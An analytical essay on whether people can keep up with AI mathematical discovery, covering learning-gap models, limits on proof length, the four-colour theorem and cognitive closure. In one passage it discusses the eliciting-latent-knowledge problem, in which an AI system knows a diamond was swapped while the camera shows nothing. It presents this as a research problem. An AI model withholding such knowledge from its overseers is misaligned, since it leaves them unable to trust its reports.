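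Suppose AI systems discover a steady *g* = 100 units a year and *k* is ½ per year. The gap widens until it reaches *g*/*k* = 200 units, at which point people learn as fast as the systems discover. People are then two years behind. This delay is 1/*k*, so it would still be two years if the systems discovered 1,000 units a year.

If the machine frontier grows exponentially, as *M* = e^(*gt*), the different measures no longer agree. In the long run,

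$$\frac{H}{M}\to\frac{k}{k+g},\qquad \text{delay}\to\frac{\ln(1+g/k)}{g}$$

With *g* = *k* = 1 per year, the machine frontier multiplies by about 2.7 every year. People end up understanding half as much as the machines have found, and they are a little over eight months behind. Both figures then hold steady. But the amount that nobody understands also multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the gap grows exponentially when measured by that amount, even though the time lag does not grow.

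The delay alone can be misleading. If *g* rises to 4, people will be less than five months behind instead of eight, but they will understand only a fifth of what the machines have found instead of half. The delay is shorter only because nearly everything the machines have found is a few months old.

A fourth measure is the share of results that anyone understands. This can differ a lot from *H*/*M* because results are not equally important. One good idea may explain 50 theorems and suddenly raise the share. But the Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematics. These would push the share towards zero without leaving anybody worse off.

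### What a ceiling changes

These results are fairly reassuring, but they depend on people learning faster as the gap widens. Nelson and Phelps had a reason to assume this, since more unused technology means more money to be made from adopting it. Understanding is different because people don't read faster in proportion to the number of unread papers, although a larger backlog may attract more readers and lets them choose better papers.

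Suppose, then, that people can never learn more than *c* units a year.

| Machine discovery | Human learning | Amount not understood | Ratio *H*/*M* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, *g* a year | *k* times the gap | settles at *g*/*k* | approaches 1 | settles at 1/*k* |
| Exponential, at rate *g* | *k* times the gap | grows forever | settles at *k*/(*k* + *g*) | settles at ln(1 + *g*/*k*)/*g* |
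| Steady, *g* a year | at most *c*, which is less than *g* | grows forever | settles at *c*/*g* | grows forever |
| Exponential | at most *c* | grows forever | falls towards 0 | grows forever |

For example, let *g* and *k* be 1 per year again and let *c* be 10 units a year. The ceiling makes no difference for the first three years, by the end of which the machines have found 20 units and people understand 10. By year ten the machines have found about 22,000 units and people understand 80, which puts them 5.6 years behind. By year 20 people are nearly 15 years behind. Once people hit the ceiling, they fall almost a year further behind every year.

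If there is a fixed ceiling on how fast people can learn, they will eventually fall behind on all these measures when discovery grows exponentially, however slow that growth is. They can keep up on all of them if discovery proceeds at a steady rate below the ceiling.

People can also fall behind without any fixed ceiling. What they can learn next may depend on how much they already understand, as it does for a student who has missed the first half of a course. A simple way to write this is

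$$H' = k\,(M-H)\,\frac{H}{M}$$

When the gap is small, this is nearly the same as the earlier equation. But *H* can no longer grow faster than the rate *k*, however wide the gap becomes. If *k* is greater than *g*, the ratio *H*/*M* settles at 1 − *g*/*k*. Otherwise it falls towards zero. With *g* = *k* = 1, people now slowly fall further behind, instead of staying eight months behind as they did in the first version.

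Benhabib (2003), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compares the two kinds of equation using the productivity of a range of countries from 1960 to 1995. The data favour the second kind, in which a country that starts with too little human capital can grow more slowly than the leader and never catch up. Countries differ from students, and a lagging country can hire people who already understand the leader's technology, whereas no one already understands a machine's discovery. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will learn faster because they are far behind.

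"Without limit" also assumes that discovery keeps growing forever, which no physical process does. Nelson and Phelps show that if the technology stops advancing, the gap shrinks to nothing. The gap would then be bounded, but closing it could take many lifetimes. If the machines in the example stopped in year ten, people learning 10 units a year would need nearly 2,200 years to catch up.

### How firm the human ceiling is

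The simplest argument that human learning has a limit is that people can read only so much. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 300 days a year, will read 1.8 billion words in 50 years. According to *Plea to publish less* (2022), scientists now publish over two million papers a year, about as many as they had published in total by 1960. One year's papers would take one person between five and six lifetimes to read, assuming 5,000 words each. The 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would take more than 50 lifetimes, at three quarters of a word per token.

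But nobody has to read the discarded attempts. The final manuscript takes under six hours to read, at 500 words a page, but experts still struggled with it. Word count is therefore a poor measure of what people have to learn. It greatly exaggerates the difficulty when a short account exists, and understates it when the account is short but hard to follow.

A better measure would be how long people need to reach the frontier of a field. The economist Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that people are born knowing almost nothing and absorb information "at a limited rate". If knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He looked for signs of this burden in American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three:

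- Inventors were getting older when they obtained their first patent, by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became more specialised. Their tendency to switch fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.

The ages are the least reliable of these data. Jones got them from a website that matched names and postcodes to birth dates. The site gave a unique match for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and he acknowledges that they were not a random sample. The measure of specialisation covers only people who applied for a second patent within three years.

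His comparison between fields is more surprising, because inventors in deeper fields were hardly any older when they started, although they were more specialised and worked in larger teams. He measured a field's depth by counting the earlier patents behind each new one, including the patents those had cited, and so on. In 31 of 36 categories of technology, including X-rays and furniture, the average age at first patent was about 29. Patents on drugs had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

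People in deeper fields therefore don't seem to study longer than people in other fields. They learn a narrower part of their field and find colleagues who know the rest. Jones explains this as an economic choice, since a longer education costs more and leaves less time to earn from it. His evidence is consistent with a limit on how fast one person can learn, but it doesn't show that anyone has learned as much as they could in a lifetime. It also ends in 1999, before most of the tools people now use to study existed.

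### Whether discovery is accelerating

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the period from May to November 2026 "the craziest six months in math history". Half a year is a short time from which to infer a growth rate. When a company releases hundreds of manuscripts on one day, the timing reflects when it chose to publish more than how fast its system was working. The strongest reason to expect acceleration is that AI systems might speed up the research that improves them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis looks similar to some of that research, but Understanding AI concludes that nobody knows whether the proof means faster progress in the coming months. The ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

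Whether knowledge growth is accelerating also depends on how knowledge is measured. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. The number of papers grew exponentially, but their measure of knowledge grew roughly linearly. They treated papers as points in a network linked by citations, and defined knowledge as the amount by which knowing the network's structure reduces uncertainty about it. By this measure, a thousand papers with few citation links to other work would add little knowledge.

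Kang and colleagues found the same linear growth in patents and in individual disciplines, with occasional bends where growth shifted from one steady rate to another. Bends were more likely when a field had a highly disruptive paper, one that later authors cite without citing the work it was based on. They think people who see an explosion of knowledge have mistaken these local bursts for the overall trend. On their account, mathematics in 2026 might be at a bend, after which knowledge would grow faster but still linearly.

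This would be good news, since people can keep up with steady discovery if it stays below the fastest rate at which they can learn. But the measure is new, Kang and colleagues admit that it isn't widely accepted, and it ignores the content of the papers. They also looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found that the average time to prove one has not changed over the decades. This is weak evidence because it leaves out conjectures that are still open.

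Using a different method, Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, also found that more papers don't necessarily mean more ideas. She counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized batches of titles, drawn from 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The range of topics did not always grow in the same periods as the number of papers.

Both studies provide little evidence about machine science, because people made the discoveries in them. The trend may have been linear because somebody had to understand each new piece of knowledge. If human learning limited the pace of discovery, an AI system that doesn't need people to understand its earlier results could make discoveries faster than that trend.

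### Dividing the work

No single person has to keep up with a whole subject, because a team can divide it among its members, as inventors already do. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which was Ted Hoff's idea and which he worked on with Stan Mazor. They didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did.

His theory represents the knowledge behind an application, such as aircraft, as a circle whose depth grows as technology advances. Each innovator's education covers a fraction *b* of the circle, so a team needs 1/*b* people (rounded up) to cover all of it. If the depth doubles and people study no more than before, each person covers half as much of the circle and the team has to be twice as large.

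Adding people to a team works well when growth is slow, but it soon becomes impractical when growth is exponential. If the depth doubled every year, a team of two would need 2,048 members after ten years. After 32 years it would need about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. In Jones' theory, technology can keep growing exponentially only because the population does too, so that the growing number of researchers makes up for each one contributing less.

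Teams also have drawbacks that the circle leaves out. *The Memory of Science* (2016) reports that the number of coauthors per paper in the natural sciences has grown by 4% a year for half a century, about a sevenfold increase. But Milojević found that papers by large teams cover a significantly smaller range of topics than the same number of papers by small teams. Large teams may therefore be better at studying one topic in depth than at keeping up with discoveries across many.

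### Whether machines can explain as fast as they discover

AI systems could also help explain discoveries. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers how to train a system to report what it knows. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system may know that someone has replaced the diamond with a fake even though the picture looks normal. Training it to report this is difficult because trainers can only correct answers they can judge.

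One strategy is for AI assistants to teach the trainers more about the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They see no reason why the traditional process should keep up with AI systems that learn extremely quickly. But AI might automate this process, which could let human understanding keep pace. For the sake of argument, they assume the assistants are honest and do their best.

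Their objection is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the network by small amounts in whatever direction improves its predictions. These adjustments don't have to correspond to steps a person could follow, whereas scientists change their picture of the world in ways they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Training an assistant that can teach people everything the vault's system knows might therefore take far more computation than training the system itself. Their example is a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which could easily take much more computation to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold.

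Suppose that explaining a result takes *q* times as much computation as finding it. A laboratory that explains everything it finds then uses *q*/(1 + *q*) of its computation on explanations. If *q* is 0.05, that is about 5%, which most laboratories could spare. If *q* is 10, it is 91%, and the laboratory makes discoveries at an eleventh of the speed of a rival that explains nothing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training, so they would reject this one. Their objection is therefore to the amount of computation that explanations take, and it doesn't show that people couldn't follow them.

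It is also not a forecast. In their method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any plausible case in which it fails, because they want a strategy that works however capable AI becomes. They accept that science may be the more efficient process for some kinds of knowledge. Some work has also turned out to be easy to explain, such as the paper that Radziwiłł condensed to half a page.

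Christiano, Cotra and Xu partially answer their own objection by pointing out that people can study the finished model instead of rediscovering what it has learned. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and handed us the code. Working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code and a running copy we might do it in a few years. Once we had matched parts of the code to familiar things, our understanding might "click into place". Human education already works somewhat like this, since a physics student learns in a few years what physicists took centuries to find. They aren't satisfied with this answer, because they want to know how people could tell a correct match from one that only looks correct.

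Even very good explanations might only postpone the problem. If discovery doubles every year, people whose tutor helps them learn a quarter faster would still fall just as far behind, about four months later. With explanations that take a hundredth of the time to learn, the delay would be less than seven years. To keep up indefinitely, people would need explanations that go on improving as fast as discovery grows.

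New theories can replace many old facts with a few principles. A student who knows Newton's laws doesn't need a separate rule for every falling object. But Jones found that inventors were starting later and specialising more, which suggests that this kind of compression hasn't been enough so far. If textbooks had condensed knowledge as fast as it accumulated, inventors would have had no obvious reason to do either.

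Better teaching is still worth more when discovery is fast. Nelson and Phelps showed that the return to education rises with the speed of technical progress. In the version of their model without a ceiling, raising *k* from 1 to 1.25 increases *H*/*M* from 50% to 56% if *g* is 1, but only from 91% to 93% if *g* is 0.1.

### Choosing what to understand

Most results may not be worth learning. By the measure that Kang and colleagues use, about 9% of papers account for about 91% of knowledge. People trying to keep pace with AI could aim to understand a large share of the knowledge, however small a share of the papers that involves.

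Choosing the 9% is difficult because the measure depends on which papers other researchers later cited, so it can identify an important result only after people have started using it. Somebody has to judge the importance of a new machine result while knowing very little about it. Live Science argues that this kind of judgement will become scarcer than the ability to produce proofs. Timothy Nguyen, whose reply to the Fields medallists appeared in Proofs and Prompts, expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

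The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October illustrate such a backlog. The Indian Express reports that they fall into 372 families of related results. If one specialist could explain a family in a month, the whole release would take 31 person-years, so 31 specialists could clear it in a year, which is manageable. If a release of that size came out every week, keeping up would take about 1,600 specialists working full time, and many of these subjects have only a few experts. As in the model, whether a backlog stays bounded depends on how fast results arrive compared with the fastest rate at which people can process them.

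Each result could also take much more than a month to understand. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician says that human mathematicians can't understand most of the manuscripts as they stand. According to a preprint reported in The Indian Express, OpenAI's formal proof for the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the argument in its manuscript. If that is right, someone could master the manuscript and still not understand the proof that the program checked.

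Machines have made it much faster to confirm that a proof is correct, which is the first degree of understanding. Thomas Hales estimated that it took about 20 work-years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorems are different, but the improvement is very large. Even so, only 300 of OpenAI's results had a formal proof when The Indian Express counted. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it.

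That mistake also shows the weakness of choosing which results to understand. Ignoring a result is safe only if nobody builds on it. The most useful measure may therefore be the share of results *in use* that people understand. Capping the use of results that people don't understand would keep that share high, even as the archive of unread results grew without limit.

People can learn quickly when they choose a result to study. In May, after OpenAI published its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, human researchers took only a week to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But the problem was famous, and experts could evidently pick up the technique.

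More people could do this work if the profession rewarded it. According to Nautilus, many mathematicians now argue that PhD students should have to find a solution and also explain it to other mathematicians and to scientists in other fields. If thousands of students each explained one machine result, people could understand considerably more of these results. At present, volunteers do this work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected in The Indian Express to releasing a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expecting researchers to check them without pay.

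### Slowing discovery to the pace of understanding

The gap is certain to stay bounded if someone slows the machines down. In the earlier example, people reached their ceiling of 10 units a year in year three. Suppose a regulator also limits discovery to 10 units a year from then on. By year ten, the machines have found 90 units instead of about 22,000, and people are one year behind instead of 5.6.

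In both cases, though, people understand 80 units, so the limit has only prevented some 21,900 units of results that nobody would have understood by then. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those results were. If most were theorems, the world has lost some useful facts and avoided very little danger. If they included treatments that work for unknown reasons, people have died who could have been saved. If they included plans that an AI system would have carried out by itself, the limit may have been well worth imposing.

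Terence Tao thinks the speed of discovery affects how well people learn. In an October lecture at Caltech, reported by The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses that guide people as they explore mathematics, and warned that a machine that reaches the solution too quickly may cut the exploration short. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. If he is right, people would end up understanding more if discovery slowed down.

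Limiting the pace of machine discovery could also slow human learning, because some discoveries will be better ways to teach or ideas that simplify older results. A sensible limit would let those through first.

Whoever sets the limit also needs to know the fastest pace at which people can learn, and nobody has measured that for any real field. The examinations in the stepwise procedure would give an estimate as a by-product. In the invented electricity grid example, the engineers could master about five more conditions a year, and a system held to that pace would never get far ahead of them.

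## Whether some discoveries lie beyond human understanding

Slowing discovery down helps people understand a result only if they could understand it given enough time. The argument from limits holds that some true results have no explanation a person could take in, however long and well they were taught, and that an open-ended system will eventually reach some of these results. If both claims are right, part of the understanding gap is permanent, and a strict legibility cap would shut those results out forever.

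### Badly explained or too complex

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes between a proof that is badly explained and one that is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. A better writer can make the first kind understandable, so only the second supports the argument that human limits put some discoveries beyond our understanding. It can be hard to tell which kind a new proof is.

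The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have seemed beyond human understanding. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's written version was about 60,000 pages long. A specialist reading ten pages a day, 300 days a year, would need 20 years to finish it. But Alpöge bet that most of it was unnecessary, and within two weeks there were versions of under 2,000 pages.

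Before the proof existed, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, told Dwarkesh Patel that it might link two existing fields, build a new theory, or work through a very long chain of reasoning (*Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*). Experts understand links between fields quickly. When an AI system solved an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers this year by borrowing an idea from probability, one sentence was enough for a specialist to see how to continue. A new theory takes much longer to understand, and Sanderson wondered whether a machine's theory might be alien to people.

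Sanderson's closest human example is the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, for which a respected Japanese mathematician invented a new way of thinking. Other mathematicians took a long time just to work out what he was saying, and Sanderson thinks the proof is probably wrong. Without a formal proof, it is hard to tell a result that nobody understands from a mistake.

### How long a proof has to be

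Logicians have exact results about proofs that are too long to read. Take a formal theory *T*, such as ZFC, the system of set theory on which most mathematics rests. Assume that *T* is consistent, that it includes ordinary arithmetic, and that a program can check its proofs. Write |φ| for the number of symbols in a statement φ, and ℓ_T(φ) for the number of symbols in its shortest proof in *T*. Then for every function *f* that a program can compute, *T* has a theorem φ with

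$$\ell_T(\varphi) > f(|\varphi|)$$

So no computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, limits how long the shortest proof can be.

If such a limit existed, a program could decide which statements are theorems. Given a statement of *n* symbols, the program would work out *f*(*n*), list every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any is a proof of the statement. If none is, the statement has no proof. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end with a correct answer. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for a theory as rich as *T*, so no such limit *f* can exist.

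The theorem doesn't give an example, but an idea of Kurt Gödel's leads to one. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in *T* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", which logicians can write as a claim about whole numbers. If the statement had such a proof, it would be false, and *T* could also prove it false by checking that proof. *T* would then contradict itself. Since *T* is consistent, no such proof exists, and the statement is true. *T* can prove this by checking each of the finitely many strings with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The statement is therefore a theorem, and its shortest proof in *T* has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

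Nobody will ever read that proof, yet the paragraph above explains why the statement is true. This was possible because we assumed that *T* is consistent, which *T* itself can't prove. If we add that assumption to *T* as an axiom, the proof becomes short.

Gödel announced a general version of this in 1936, now called the *speed-up theorem*. For a suitable stronger system *T*′ and any computable function *f*, there are infinitely many statements that both systems can prove, but for which

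$$\ell_T(\varphi) > f(\ell_{T'}(\varphi))$$

Gödel compared systems of arithmetic that allow increasingly abstract kinds of set, and measured proofs in lines instead of symbols. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short argument for the case where *T*′ is *T* with one new axiom *A* that *T* can't prove. For any statement *B*, "*A* or *B*" follows from *A* in one step, so *T*′ has a short proof of it. *T* alone can prove "*A* or *B*" exactly when *B* follows from *T* and "not *A*". If some *f* limited how much longer the proof in *T* could be, a program could search up to that limit and so decide which statements follow from *T* and "not *A*", but no program can decide that either.

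Statements like "*A* or *B*" are artificial, and nobody would want to understand them. Harvey Friedman found a more natural statement, about sequences of trees (branching diagrams), that has a short proof using infinite sets. It can also be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, but the length of any such proof is at least a tower of 1,000 twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on).

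These theorems support both sides. The first applies to *T*′ as well as *T*, so every system has theorems with unreadably long proofs, and no single set of concepts makes everything short. But a stronger system can shorten an impossibly long proof to a page. New definitions often shorten proofs too, though by less. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that his second-best theorem needed only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. Sanderson imagines an elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to thousands of incoherent pages, whereas the known proof uses elliptic curves to make the argument cleaner.

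The concepts that explain a result can also arrive long after it. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois saw that the symmetries of the solutions explain why, but reviewers rejected his papers, and he died in 1832. About forty years later, Camille Jordan turned the idea into something like modern group theory, which mathematics students now learn in a term.

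Proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols are also out of reach for machines. The argument from limits therefore depends on results whose proofs are short enough for a machine to find but too long for a person to follow in any form. None of these theorems shows how many such results there are.

The theorems about proof length also don't show that the unreadable results matter. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) points out that a computer could list the theorems of ZFC with no attention to their meaning, and that this clearly isn't the goal of mathematics. The theorems about proof length cover everything on that list, but mathematicians care about very little of it and may prefer questions whose answers they expect to be able to explain. A machine that chose its own questions might not select them this way.

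### Results with no short description

One can also ask how far any piece of information can be shortened. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program. Most strings don't, as simple counting shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only

$$1+2+4+\cdots+2^{\,n-c-1}=2^{\,n-c}-1$$

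programs with fewer than *n* − *c* bits, so less than a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings can have one. With *c* = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whether the strings have a hundred bits or a billion.

A typical string is random noise, like the television static described earlier. It contains nothing to understand, and no explanation of it can be much shorter than the string itself. The same limit would apply to machine discoveries if they were typical strings, but scientists look for patterns, and a pattern makes a shorter description possible.

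Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand. "The shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ZFC, and the first in alphabetical order if there are several" picks out a single proof in one line. A short program could print that proof by trying every string in turn, so the proof's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny however many pages it fills, but the description explains none of it. Sanderson suggested to Patel that Kolmogorov complexity might help to define elegance in mathematics, though he didn't expect this to be easy. Any such definition would also have to count the work of unpacking the description. Charles Bennett's *logical depth* does this by measuring how long a nearly shortest program takes to run.

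It is also hard to show that a result has no short explanation. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent theory, there is a fixed limit above which the theory can't prove how complex any particular string is, even as a lower bound. Nearly all strings longer than that limit are incompressible, but the theory can't prove this of any one of them. People who fail to find a shorter description usually can't tell whether none exists or they haven't looked hard enough.

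Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run every step or do about as much work. By contrast, an astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet orbiting a single star will be in a million years, without calculating the steps in between.

Wolfram's best-known example is rule 30. It acts on a row of black and white cells, and each new row depends on the one above. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell will be black in the next row when the cell itself, its right neighbour or both are black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell will be black in the next row only when the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the column of cells below it looks random. Nobody knows a substantially better way to find the colour of the millionth cell in that column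 than computing the rows. Wolfram believes there is no great shortcut, though nobody has proved this for rule 30.

Anyone can learn rule 30 in a minute, so irreducibility limits what people can predict more than what they can understand. The colour of the millionth cell may have no reason beyond the calculation itself, which a machine also has to do. Wolfram accepts that irreducible processes can have predictable features. Nobody can follow every molecule in a storm, but meteorologists can still explain why it is windy.

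Irreducibility is a bigger problem for a legibility cap than for mathematics. An AI system might propose a rule for the electricity grid that every engineer understands, but whose effects in a large storm they could learn only by running a simulation.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is a famous, concrete example of the limits above. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The five-colour version has a proof that fits on a page, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used over a thousand hours of computer time to prove the four-colour version in 1976.

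The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions, called configurations, and showed two things:

- The list is *unavoidable*. Every such smallest map has to contain at least one configuration from it.
- Each configuration is *reducible*. If a map contains it, one can make the map smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a colouring of the original.

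The smallest map therefore contains something that it can't contain, so there is no such map.

The computer checks reducibility by considering the colourings of the ring of regions around a configuration. A ring of 14 regions can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways. In the simplest kind of check, the computer shows that each colouring either extends to the regions inside the ring or can be made to do so by swapping some colours. At a minute per colouring, a person working eight hours a day would need more than a year to check a single configuration of that size.

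In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 configurations, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a program checked. These steps made the theorem more certain and the proof shorter. But fifty years after Appel and Haken, no one has published an accepted proof that people can check without a computer. Many able mathematicians have tried to find one, so lack of attention isn't the reason, though it might be for one of OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts.

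The four colour theorem is the best evidence here that an important result can remain hard to understand for a long time despite new concepts, but it doesn't prove that the result always will. Nobody has shown that a short argument is impossible, and half a century is not much longer than Galois's idea needed. It is also unclear whether people are missing anything. There may be a deep, undiscovered reason why four colours are enough. Or there may be only 633 separate facts that happen to hold, in which case anyone who knows the plan of the proof already understands all there is to understand.

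### Cognitive closure

The limits discussed so far concern the results, but some philosophers think the human mind also has limits that shortening the results wouldn't remove. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp that property. He thought people are closed in this way to whatever connects the brain with conscious experience, even though the connection is perfectly natural. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they aren't. A rat can learn many mazes, he says, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

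Their case can be set out in four steps:

1. The human mind is a biological organ with a particular structure.
2. A structure that makes some ideas easy to form makes others hard or impossible. Chomsky compares this to the genes that let an embryo grow arms and also stop it growing wings.
3. Other animals have limits of this kind, and there is no reason to think that people are the one exception.
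4. There are therefore probably truths that no person can understand.

Few people would dispute the first step. The second is plausible for what people grasp without help, but physicists have learned to use quantum mechanics, which hardly anyone finds natural. Chomsky answers that since Newton's time scientists have given up on making the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. On this view, physicists understand the theory of gravity but not gravity itself. That may be so, but a physicist who can say what the theory implies and apply it to new cases has the third and fourth degrees of understanding and would pass any examination a panel could set. A mystery in Chomsky's sense needn't prevent people from keeping pace with a machine.

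The third step relies on a comparison of people with rats that leaves out language. Nobody can tell a rat what a prime number is, but a person who would never have noticed the pattern in the maze can learn it from someone else in a minute. That other animals cannot grasp some ideas is much weaker evidence about a species that can write its ideas down, criticise them and invent new notation.

### Universal explainers

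The physicist David Deutsch draws the opposite conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes.
2. People can carry out any computation too, because notes and computers extend their memory and speed.
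3. To understand something is a matter of having the right ideas, which amount to a kind of program, so no explanation needs a kind of brain that people lack.
4. People can therefore understand whatever any other intelligence could understand.

Deutsch thinks a superhuman machine could have more memory and speed than an unaided person, but not a different kind of understanding. In his view, claiming otherwise means claiming that the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

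The first two steps are widely accepted, at least as claims about what is possible in principle. The argument could fail at the third. A person with enough paper could do all of AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand. They would play exactly as AlphaZero does and have no more idea than before why the moves are good. So someone could be able to carry out any computation without being able to understand its result.

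Deutsch would agree that running the program isn't enough, since he thinks people understand things by creating explanations. But then he also needs to claim that people can create every explanation there is, and he does, calling them "universal explainers". The history of science gives this claim some support, because people who evolved to hunt and gather went on to explain the stars. But it doesn't follow from the universality of computers, because ordinary laptops are universal in that sense too, apart from their limited memory, and most of them will never create an explanation.

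Neither McGinn and Chomsky nor Deutsch can point to a decisive case, because nobody can show whether a truth that no one understands today will still be closed to us in a century. Machine mathematics might give them better evidence, because it is producing many theorems that are certainly true but that nobody can yet explain. If people and their AI tutors worked on these for decades and came to understand nearly all of them, Deutsch's view would look stronger. If they still couldn't understand some of the important ones, closure would be easier to believe, although the four-colour theorem shows how hard such a failure would be to interpret.

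### One lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time, which nobody has. AlphaZero does roughly 1.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position. A person doing one a second by hand, eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would need more than 170 years to finish them. A computer can do the multiplications instead, and Deutsch's point is that people can extend their powers with such tools.

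But notes and computers help a great deal with following each step of an argument, and less with grasping why the result holds. A reader can follow the steps by setting one aside and going on to the next. To grasp why the result holds, the reader has to see how its parts fit together, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They get round this by *chunking*, or treating a familiar group of ideas as a single one. A mathematician can think "elliptic curve" without recalling everything in the definition. A library can store any number of pages, but readers have to chunk the ideas themselves.

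Chunks take time to learn. Suppose that each new concept in a field takes a month of study, once the reader knows the concepts under it. A person could then learn 600 concepts in fifty years. A determined specialist could understand a result that depends on 400 concepts, but if it depends on 6,000, no single person could learn them all at that rate, whatever kind of brain people have. Ten specialists could divide the concepts among themselves, much as engineers divide the work on an airliner, but this works only if the parts connect through a few ideas that all ten can share. If every part depends on the details of every other part, nobody will be able to put the whole together.

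Under a legibility cap, a result that takes 500 years to learn is as far out of reach as one that needs a different brain, but the two call for different responses. Better concepts might bring the 6,000 down to 300, just as later mathematicians have often simplified their predecessors' work, so teachers and editors would have good reason to keep trying. If McGinn is right about some result, their effort would be wasted. Nobody can tell these cases apart in advance, so it seems sensible to try to simplify each result and to give up only when the attempts stop making progress. Genetic or technological enhancement might one day let a person hold or learn more, but it is too speculative to plan around.

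### Whether machines will explain what they find

Machines could also try to simplify discoveries. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, hopes that machines will explain as well as they discover. Sanderson used to expect AI systems to prove theorems and leave the explaining to people like him, but he now suspects that they will explain better than most people do. He points out that people with very original ideas, such as Albert Einstein and Claude Shannon, often wrote unusually clearly, so perhaps the same ability produces both new ideas and good explanations of them.

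The machine-written papers of 2026 don't fit this well, since mathematicians complained about the writing in nearly all of them. But companies had rewarded those systems mainly for correct results, and the same kind of system later helped people simplify the Riemann proof. The hope is reasonable for results that are just badly explained, but if a result really needs 6,000 concepts, even a perfect teacher could only tell people that it does.

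Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, expects machines to make discoveries that cannot be explained to people. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) estimates that language models were growing about tenfold a year, while the brains of human ancestors took 10 million years to triple in size. He thinks that machines may find concepts more powerful than symmetry, one of the most useful ideas in physics, and that people may never understand some of them. He looks forward to reading machine-written papers on problems that people have long struggled with, and to seeing the research go beyond his own "cognitive horizon".

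Schwartz was answering Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. People often make a similar claim, that you don't understand an idea until you can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have nearly the same mental capacity on the scale of evolution, and that nobody expects a person to teach calculus to a cat. This is the same argument as the rat in the maze, and the same objection applies. His comparison of model size with brain size doesn't help much either, because we can't tell which concepts a brain or a network can form from its number of connections or parameters.

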